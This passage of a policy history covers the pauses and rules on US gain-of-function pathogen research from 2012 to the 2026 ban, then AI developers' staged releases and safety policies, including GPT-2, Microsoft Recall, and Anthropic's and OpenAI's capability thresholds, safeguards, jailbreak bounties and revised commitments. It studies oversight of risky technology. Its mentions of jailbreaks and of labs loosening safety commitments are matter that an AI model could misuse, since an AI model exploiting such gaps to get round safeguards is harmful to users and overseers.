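By then the researchers had stopped some of their work themselves. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012) carries the announcement of January 20, 2012, in which Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause of 60 days. Altogether 39 people signed. Paul Keim, the biosecurity board's chair, had promoted the idea with the two lead researchers, and they modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. (CIDRAP is the University of Minnesota's Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy, which runs a news service.)

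The signatories agreed not to do experiments that would make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or to work with live strains that could already spread between ferrets. Other work on H5N1 could continue. They defended their research as safe and important, and wanted time to find "the best solutions for opportunities and challenges" that it raised. This goal was too vague to determine when the pause should end.

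The researchers extended the 60-day pause to a year so that governments and institutions could review the safety and security of the work. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close, so researchers who had their governments' approval should go ahead.

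Governments disagreed about how much containment was enough. Fouchier and colleagues acknowledged that the Dutch government's advisers still considered an enhanced level 3 laboratory appropriate for the Erasmus experiments, but Canada's public health agency required level 4, the highest, for any H5N1 virus that could spread efficiently between people.

In January 2013 the original signatories and one new one declared the pause over in a letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They considered enhanced level 3 conditions suitable but recognized that some countries might require level 4. They acknowledged that the research carried risks, but argued that the benefits outweighed them because an H5N1 virus that spreads between mammals might emerge in nature anyway.

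The last step of that argument needs more support. A natural threat gives scientists a good reason to study a virus, but it doesn't show that what they learn will be worth the added chance of an accident. Showing that requires an estimate of both the benefit and the risk, which critics were still asking for in 2014. The two researchers whose experiments the pause had stopped were also among those who judged that the conditions had been met.

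NIH discussed a draft of the US rules with flu researchers at a workshop in December 2012, and the researchers cited that discussion as one reason to resume their work. NIH's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued the final framework on February 21, 2013, about a month after the pause ended. From then on, officials above the funding agency had to review any proposed research likely to make H5N1 transmissible between mammals through the air.

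Such a proposal had to meet seven criteria. The first was that the virus must be one that could evolve naturally. Epstein considers this the most important criterion and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a pathogen that would never arise outside a laboratory does little to prepare for a natural outbreak, and the laboratory becomes the only likely source of an outbreak of that pathogen.

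The virus was as dangerous at the end of the first pause as it had been before. Governments had reviewed the containment, and the United States was about to add a funding review. Both measures could reduce the risk but not remove it.

### The 2014 accidents and the funding pause

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories reported several safety failures. Akst reports in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that as many as 75 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had contact with live anthrax in June. A few weeks later, employees of the Food and Drug Administration found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage, about 35 years after laboratories were supposed to have removed or destroyed their stocks. In a third incident, laboratory staff accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1.

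None of these accidents involved an engineered virus, but they mattered to the argument because they happened at leading federal laboratories, whose safety procedures should have been among the best in the country. If CDC could send out live anthrax by mistake, a university laboratory could presumably make a mistake with a flu virus.

Scientists responded by forming two groups. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had produced a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits and compared the experiments with safer ones. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. They added that research often has unexpected results, which makes its risks and benefits hard to assess accurately.

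On October 17, 2014, the White House paused federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The pause applied to every federal agency, although only the Department of Health and Human Services had funded the experiments that started the dispute. An agency head could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022), a briefing for the US Congress, the pause initially affected 18 projects and contracts, seven of which later received exemptions.

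Some laboratories could keep working during the funding pause. For at least two projects, NIH redirected the funds within the same awards to research that the pause did not cover. Scientists with private or foreign funding could continue the kind of experiment that it did cover.

Unlike the flu researchers in 2012, the White House said at the start what would end its pause. The pause would last until the government had completed a "robust and broad deliberative process" and adopted a new policy on such research. Nobody had to show that laboratory accidents had become rarer or that the experiments were worth their risk, so the condition could be met even if the government's experts still disagreed about the size of the danger.

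### What the government asked its advisers

The deliberations took about a year and a half. The National Academies held two international symposia, in December 2014 and March 2016. Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, delivered a risk and benefit analysis in April 2016 that ran to about 1,000 pages, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The biosecurity board also had a paper on ethics to draw on.

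Any such analysis depends on accident rates that are hard to know. Suppose ten laboratories work with an enhanced virus for ten years. Each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting it escape, and one escape in ten starts a pandemic. The chance of a pandemic over the decade is then about 1%. If a pandemic would kill ten million people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths. If escapes are a hundred times rarer, the expected toll is 1,000.

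These numbers are only illustrative, but the Cambridge Working Group was right that nobody could call the work justified without comparing its benefits with some such figure. Scientists for Science were also right that the figure would be uncertain, as would the number of lives the research might save. But that uncertainty counts against a confident approval as much as against a confident ban, and not knowing the accident rate is no reason to treat it as zero when the worst outcome is a pandemic.

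In May 2016 the biosecurity board recommended reviewing experiments that it called "gain-of-function research of concern". These were experiments that scientists could reasonably anticipate would produce a pathogen likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death.

The board's definition depended on the pathogen an experiment produced, regardless of which one the researcher started with. The 2013 framework and the 2014 pause had listed particular viruses, so they did not cover work on others. But the definition was narrower than the pause in one respect, because the resulting pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, while the pause had covered making a listed virus more transmissible or more virulent.

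Some researchers objected that nobody can know a new pathogen's properties in advance, since otherwise the experiment would be unnecessary. Epstein replies that a safety review has to happen before the experiment, so it has to rely on informed predictions. He is right about the timing, but the review then depends heavily on the judgment of whoever makes the predictions.

### How a review procedure ended the pause

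The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy turned the board's advice into guidance, which it published on January 9, 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. The guidance described the kind of review each department would need before it could fund the research again, but it did not lift the pause.

HHS adopted its own version, the "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" (P3CO) framework, on December 19, 2017. The same day, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) told researchers that funding could resume under the framework. The pause had lasted 38 months. It formally continued for every other department because none had adopted a review procedure.

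The framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", a term that took over the board's two properties. It set out eight criteria for HHS reviewers to consider:

1. Independent experts have found the project scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen it would create is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No equally effective method would answer the same question at less risk.
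5. The researchers and their institution have shown that they can work safely and securely and respond quickly to accidents.
6. The researchers are likely to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government to manage risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The project is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion is a looser form of the "No Blue Sky" principle. The White House no longer required that nature could produce the pathogen, because a future pandemic might come from an engineered one. The third criterion has no numerical threshold, so two careful reviewers could draw different conclusions from the same estimates. Epstein also noticed that the wording of the White House guidance required projects to satisfy its principles, whereas HHS reviewers only had to "consider" them. He did not know whether this difference affected any decision.

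A proposal first went through NIH's ordinary scientific review. NIH staff then checked whether a project they wanted to fund might create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. If they thought it might, they referred it to a multidisciplinary group at HHS. The group could accept the project, reject it, or accept it on condition that the researchers changed some experiments or added safeguards. NIH made the final decision on funding, but under the White House guidance it could not fund a project that HHS had rejected.

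Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long argued for stricter review, told CIDRAP the framework was "a small step forward", but he saw a flaw in the fourth criterion. If a researcher asks whether a particular natural strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, the only way to know for certain is to do the dangerous experiment, so the criterion "will always be satisfied". Lipsitch thought the answer was not very useful, because every natural strain is different. Reviewers could avoid the problem only by asking whether the question was worth answering, which the criterion didn't require.

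Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected to an exemption for surveillance. HHS did not count a pathogen as enhanced if researchers had modified it while monitoring natural viruses or developing vaccines. Inglesby pointed out that a new pandemic strain is just as dangerous when its makers had a good purpose. The biosecurity board had said these activities would usually not need review, but it had wanted to review any that produced a pathogen with both properties.

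### Four projects in seven years

*Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for strategic preparedness and response, lists only four projects reviewed in the framework's lifetime.

| Project | Referred to HHS | Decision on the enhanced-pathogen work | What NIH did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | 2018 | Acceptable with recommended changes | Released the funds in 2019 |
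| Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with recommended changes | Released the funds in 2019 |
| Part of a network of influenza research centres | 2019 | Not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the other parts |
| Proposal not made public | 2024 | Not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of it |

The first two projects had begun in 2013 and lost their gain-of-function funding in the pause. That funding resumed more than four years later, well over a year after the pause had officially ended. The approvals added new terms meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks. As in 2013, this was mitigation, because HHS accepted dangerous experiments under conditions.

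The two refusals show that the reviewers did not approve everything. Accounts of the third project differ. In January 2022 the Congressional Research Service reported that HHS had approved it with additional safeguards, and that the researchers had then switched to methods without enhanced pathogens. ASPR later said that HHS had found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable and that NIH had recommended removing it from the project. In both accounts that work did not go ahead, but outsiders could not be sure whether the reviewers or the researchers had stopped it.

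Eleven of the 18 paused projects never received an exemption, yet HHS reviewed only two of the paused projects. The others may have ended, changed direction or fallen outside the narrower definition.

Epstein found the total of four surprising, as did people who had helped write the policy. He compared it with a survey of biosafety professionals by Gillum and colleagues, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Even if some of them worked at the same institution, their answers would imply that dozens of institutions did such work, but there was fewer than one review a year. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition, or most of the relevant research never reached the reviewers. Private funding could explain some of the gap, as could work that had not come up for a new grant. Four reviews are too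 few to show whether the framework worked.

### Secrecy, self-review and private money

Inglesby had wanted to see the framework working before the government ended the pause. He complained that HHS had not explained how reviewers would weigh risks against benefits or judge whether a laboratory was competent, and suggested that agencies publish their experience. HHS eventually posted short accounts of its decisions but withheld the proposals it had refused, on the grounds that NIH had not funded the work. The Congressional Research Service could not find public figures on how many researchers had withdrawn a project once it was heading for review.

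There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Michael Osterholm, the director of CIDRAP and a member of the biosecurity board during the H5N1 dispute, worried in 2017 that the government was too relaxed about publication. If scientists discovered how Ebola could spread through the air, he did not want the public to have "a blueprint on how to do it". This is a reason to keep methods confidential, but it doesn't explain why HHS could not publish its reasons for a decision or the number of proposals that researchers withdrew.

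Critics also objected that NIH was judging its own grants. The department-level review at HHS was supposed to provide some independence, and it did for the four projects that reached it. But HHS reviewed a project only if NIH staff had decided that it met the definition.

The most disputed example is a grant that supported research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there combined parts of different bat viruses and tested the hybrids in mice with a human receptor. NIH concluded that the 2014 pause did not cover the work, and later that the 2017 framework did not either. However, it required the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original virus.

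U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the research, describes internal emails from 2016 in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. It says the NIH committee discussed concerns about the project but relied on assumptions where it could have checked further. Epstein, a critic of the oversight system, thinks NIH was within its rights because the definition required so much judgement. NIH maintains that the project could not have produced the virus that causes COVID-19, because the viruses involved were genetically too different.

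NIH was the wrong body to decide whether the pause applied to the coronavirus research, even if its decision was defensible, because it also wanted to fund that research. Its decision was therefore bound to attract suspicion once the pandemic began. An outside reviewer might have reached the same conclusion, and more people might have accepted it.

Neither the funding pause nor the 2017 framework applied to experiments that companies or foundations funded themselves, although an escaped virus would be just as dangerous. The White House acknowledged this in 2017 and called for ways to oversee all relevant research. Epstein explains that overseeing private research is difficult because the executive branch cannot control it without authority from Congress, which has traditionally been reluctant to legislate on science.

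An existing law on especially dangerous pathogens might give HHS and the Department of Agriculture authority over enhanced pathogens. They already use it to regulate listed pathogens, whoever pays for the work. But to cover enhanced pathogens, the agencies would have to define those pathogens by what they might do, and a court could find such a definition too vague to enforce. Definitions that rely on judgement are easier to defend as grant conditions than as law.

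Carrie Wolinetz gave a more favourable view of the system as a whole in testimony to a Senate committee. She conceded that policy seldom keeps up with science but said that US oversight had kept evolving as new threats emerged (Wolinetz, 2024). The rules introduced since 2012 support her point, but most of the changes followed a scandal, an accident or a pandemic, so they are weak evidence that the system could detect a problem early.

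Some virologists described how the pause had disrupted research. Paul Duprex, then at Boston University, said colleagues' work was in limbo and took a great deal of time to justify. Nobody knew what the stalled experiments might have contributed. Kawaoka planned to return to experiments he had been unable to do during the pause, when his group had studied how bird flu adapts to mammals in a system without live virus. His group's work suggests that a pause can push scientists towards safer methods, even if those methods answer only some of their questions.

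### The policy that never took effect

COVID-19 exposed a gap in the 2017 definition. The disease spread easily and had devastating effects worldwide, though it was only modestly virulent by the standards the biosecurity board had in mind. A project to create a comparable virus might therefore have escaped review because the virus didn't count as "highly virulent". In 2023 the board recommended also covering moderately transmissible and moderately virulent pathogens, and ending the exemption for surveillance and vaccine work.

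The White House adopted much of this advice in a new policy on May 6, 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the change to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan research. The policy was to replace the 2017 rules a year later and apply to all federal agencies. It also allowed waivers in a declared emergency, but each waiver would expire after 180 days unless an agency renewed it.

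Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with the New York Times (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the projects under review. Epstein regretted that the White House had dropped the requirement that a pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Without it, he argued, researchers could defend almost any risk by citing the possible value of basic knowledge. The policy still required benefits to justify risks, but an applicant can claim speculative benefits of any size.

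The 2024 policy never took effect. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. Institutions had already drawn up plans to comply, as the Congressional Research Service (CRS) notes in *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In a second briefing, CRS (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime.

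The order also began a third pause. NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would take no new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to a June notice that the University of Maine quotes for its researchers, NIH would end support for existing projects run by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in place.

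The 2025 pause was broader than the one in 2014. NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Some of the suspended work concerned antibodies and had no direct link to a pathogen. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is a poor fit for a rule meant mainly to prevent pandemics.

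### The 2026 ban

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It ended the 2017 approach, which allowed the most dangerous experiments to go ahead if they passed a review. Federal agencies may no longer fund these experiments at all, in the United States or abroad.

The ban covers research that meets two conditions. The research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, helping it resist treatment or reviving an extinct agent. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious damage to farming. The ban would very likely cover the ferret experiments of 2011 and the two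 bird flu projects that HHS approved in 2018.

Agencies can still fund research that could lead to one of these outcomes, but only after an independent body has reviewed it. The reviewers now have to establish that the project, with any changes to its design, stays outside the banned category, whereas under the 2017 framework they asked whether a dangerous experiment was worth doing and under what safeguards.

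A single review body will serve the whole government. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish an annual report on its recommendations. These rules address much of the complaint that NIH was reviewing its own grants, but the funding agencies set up the body and make the final decisions. Researchers also still make the first judgement about their own projects, though the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that report no dangerous work.

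Researchers who fail to recognize and report dangerous work can lose their current funding and access to federal life sciences money for up to five years, and so can their institutions. These penalties should lead researchers to submit more projects for review than the four that HHS saw. They may also discourage harmless work, especially since the policy covers every biological agent and leaves terms such as "substantial risk" to judgement.

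Lipsitch, who had supported stricter rules for years, thought the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believed its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP he would rather see investment in safe facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

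The rules still do not cover most private research. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must now report dangerous or potentially dangerous work that they do with other money. Those without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though failing to do so may count against them if they later seek federal funds. The government has asked a working group to explore further measures and acknowledges that it would need legislation to stop all such research. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents with software, is also exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

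As in 2014, the pause is meant to last until a review procedure is in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated July 28, keeps the suspended projects on hold until NIH has set its own requirements. The government planned to lift the suspension once agencies had issued their guidance and established the review body. Counting from July 20, the body was due by October 18, 2026, and the guidance for institutions by November 17. ASPR's page lists no 2026 reviews, only a plan for a federally funded research centre to run the review body, with details to follow. Projects that fall within the ban will not regain federal funding even after the suspension ends.

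## Early staged AI releases and company rules for holding a model back, 2019 to early 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release it in full. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) pointed to biotechnology as a field that had long debated whether to publish research that others could misuse. The company called its decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

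GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, yet it could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. It was weak by later standards. Even on familiar subjects, it produced reasonable text in only about half its attempts, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

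OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. Like the signatories of the Berg letter, it acted before anyone had observed the harm it feared.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released the smallest first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger models tended to write more reliably. The company could therefore study how people used a weaker model before releasing a stronger one.

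| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | Withheld the larger models, the training code and the data |
| May | 355 million | Published sample text from all four sizes and began sharing the two largest models with research partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a first report on misuse and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
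| November 5 | 1.5 billion | Published the full model and a tool for detecting its text |

Between releases, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. They found some people discussing misuse but no sign that anyone was carrying it out. Those people seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI thought press coverage of its own announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May.

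The staff considered governments and sophisticated criminals the most likely to have both the means and the motive for misuse. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but they could not see much of what either group was doing. The monitoring was therefore most informative about the least dangerous people. Until November it also covered only the smaller models, and a lack of interest in those was limited evidence about interest in a stronger one.

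Four universities and research centres partnered with OpenAI to study the GPT-2 models. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell study found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further on their own texts to produce propaganda for their cause.

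Detection was also difficult. OpenAI built a tool that detected about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's text, but said this was not accurate enough for the tool to be used alone. If a forum received a million posts, 1% of them from GPT-2, a detector that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of human posts would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. OpenAI estimated that a usable system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

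OpenAI released the full model anyway. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and people had found good uses for the smaller versions, such as completing computer code and correcting grammar. It also cited a second set of results from Cornell, in which people rated the credibility of each model's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the August model 6.72 and the May model 6.07. OpenAI felt more comfortable releasing the full model because its score was only slightly higher than the August model's.

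The credibility argument is weak because it compares the new model only with one that was already public. Most of the increase in credibility had come with the August release. A developer could use the same reasoning to justify releasing almost anything, provided each release was a small enough step beyond the last.

OpenAI had never said what would lead it to release the full model. By August it planned to do so within a few months unless a partner's findings or actual misuse changed its mind, so the burden of proof now fell on anyone who wanted to keep withholding the model. By November the flaw was still unsolved, and the detector mitigated it only slightly.

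### Replication and the charge of hype

OpenAI knew from the start that other researchers could build their own GPT-2. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling trained a full-sized version using about $50,000 of cloud computing. They published it before OpenAI published its own, arguing that such models were also the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

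Others were more cautious. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The AI company Hugging Face and the team behind GROVER, a similar system, also held back some of their models. OpenAI's example probably gained some time, but the Brown students showed how little one company could do alone. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable, since a motivated person could reproduce the results.

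Many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they also complained that withholding the model made the work harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms. EFF, the digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticized the company for hinting at dangers without giving evidence.

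Some mocked the final release, including The Next Web in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026), the computer scientist David Bau called it theatre for OpenAI to have held the model back, because the company had nothing at stake. He contrasted this with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back Claude Mythos Preview after seeing its hacking ability in the laboratory.

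Nobody can infer OpenAI's motives from the outcome. The fears were reasonable, and a precaution isn't foolish just because the harm did not appear. But Bau is right that the episode was a poor test of restraint, because OpenAI gave up very little by waiting.

### Microsoft Recall, a flaw with a fix

In June 2024 Microsoft was about to launch Recall, a Windows 11 feature for a new line of computers. Recall records what people do on the computer by saving screenshots as they work. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) reported that the first version kept this record in an unencrypted database that was "trivially easy to steal".

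Microsoft promised encryption for Recall and said users would have to turn the feature on themselves. Then, five days before the planned launch on June 18, it withdrew Recall from the general release. The company said in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that it would first offer the feature to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished software.

Microsoft described a redesign of Recall later that year. Users would have to confirm their identity through Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, to enable it. The software would encrypt the screenshots and isolate them from other programs, and a security chip would protect the encryption keys (Thurrott's *Microsoft Details How it Made Windows 11’s Recall Feature More Secure*). It would also filter out passwords and card numbers, and users could uninstall it.

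Windows Central's *Anything sensitive is always encrypted* (2024) described Recall as secure at last but questioned whether people would trust it. Caution was reasonable because encryption stops a thief who copies the database but not someone who can sign in as the owner, such as a controlling partner who knows the PIN. A filter that has to recognize passwords on the screen will also sometimes miss one. Both risks come from keeping the record at all, which was the purpose of the product.

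Still, Microsoft could fix the storage flaw that stopped the launch with ordinary engineering and keep the feature. Researchers had identified a specific defect, programmers already knew how to encrypt a database, and testers could check whether the company had done it.

OpenAI could not fix GPT-2 this way, because the same ability that lets a model write a convincing news summary lets it write a convincing fake. OpenAI could delay the release, watch for misuse and give other people time to prepare. A developer with a problem like Recall's can hold the release until the problem is fixed, but one with a problem like GPT-2's needs some other condition for ending the delay.

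### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic tried to settle such conditions in advance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the company had delayed its first Claude model by about six months, partly because it was unsure how safe the model was and partly to avoid starting a race. ChatGPT came out during that delay. The delay had real commercial consequences by his account, whereas OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 had no obvious ones.

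Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind later adopted its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic (2026) describes the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks as broadly similar to its own policy.

Under these policies, a company promises to have certain protections in place if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic's rule for biological and chemical weapons is one example.

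1. The company defines a dangerous capability. Here, it is that a model could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
2. Staff test the model. Anthropic originally specified the tests in advance. From October 2024 it instead required an argument that the model was far enough below the threshold.
3. If they cannot make that argument, the company applies stricter safeguards. These include safety classifiers, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and better security against theft of the model.
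4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company waits. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

Anthropic named its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It activated level 3 in May 2025 as a precaution, because its tests could not establish whether its models had crossed the threshold. The rule worked roughly as intended, and Anthropic says the rule led it to develop better classifiers.

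The same month, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could manage such a theft and that jailbreaks were a more likely route to widespread misuse. That may well be true, but Anthropic was changing a standard that it had to meet itself.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI cannot deploy a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a Critical capability, it must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical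 capabilities*, 2026).

The phrase "sufficiently minimized" leaves a lot to judgement. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that it was very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough.

Company insiders make these judgements. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. At Anthropic, specialists draft a report on the risks, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies are already creating.

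### Making a pause depend on rivals

That exception became important because both companies had begun to tie their promises to what competitors did. OpenAI did this first. It had previously said it would not release anything above "medium risk", but Fortune (2025) reported that under the April revision the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

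Anthropic went further on February 24, 2026, when it rewrote its policy. As recently as October 2024 it had affirmed "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". That commitment had applied whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it with promises that depend on the competition:

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
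|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
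| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

If two companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, none of these promises requires Anthropic to delay on safety grounds, even though the pressure to cut corners would be greatest then. Anthropic would also have to judge for itself how large its lead was and how safe its rivals were, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

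The first two promises also cover only "highly capable" models, which the February version defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one. A model that crossed only the biological weapons threshold would not trigger them. For biological weapons risks, Anthropic promised to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It recommended stricter measures for the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

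### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic had also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The company found it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act on evidence like this.

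Finally, some safeguards that Anthropic might need later could be impossible for a company to build alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that found security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require government help. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it preferred to change the policy openly.

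Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Critics asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic would not keep its own. The year before, Amodei had told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well".

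The critics make the stronger case about how much the old promise was worth. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, but it already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the developer. Anthropic always called its policy a living document, so it was entitled to revise it. But outsiders cannot rely on a restriction that a developer can drop when it expects the restriction to become a burden.

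Anthropic has a stronger case that pausing alone would not help, at least where rivals already sell equally capable models. But if a company is the first to build something dangerous, its pause keeps that capability from everyone else for a while. Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in that situation, for the narrow class of models the policy covers.

The February policy also relies more on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a roadmap of non-binding safety goals against which it grades itself. It has met some of these goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system meant to find jailbreaks at least as well as the outside participants in its reward programme. Such progress is valuable, but missing a non-binding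 goal does not stop a release.

Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy did not require it, but left the decision to Anthropic.

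In November 2026, Amodei still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that developers needed to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to work on security (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). OpenAI had told Axios in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the document in 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

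## Prompt injection and the agents released despite it, 2022 to 2026

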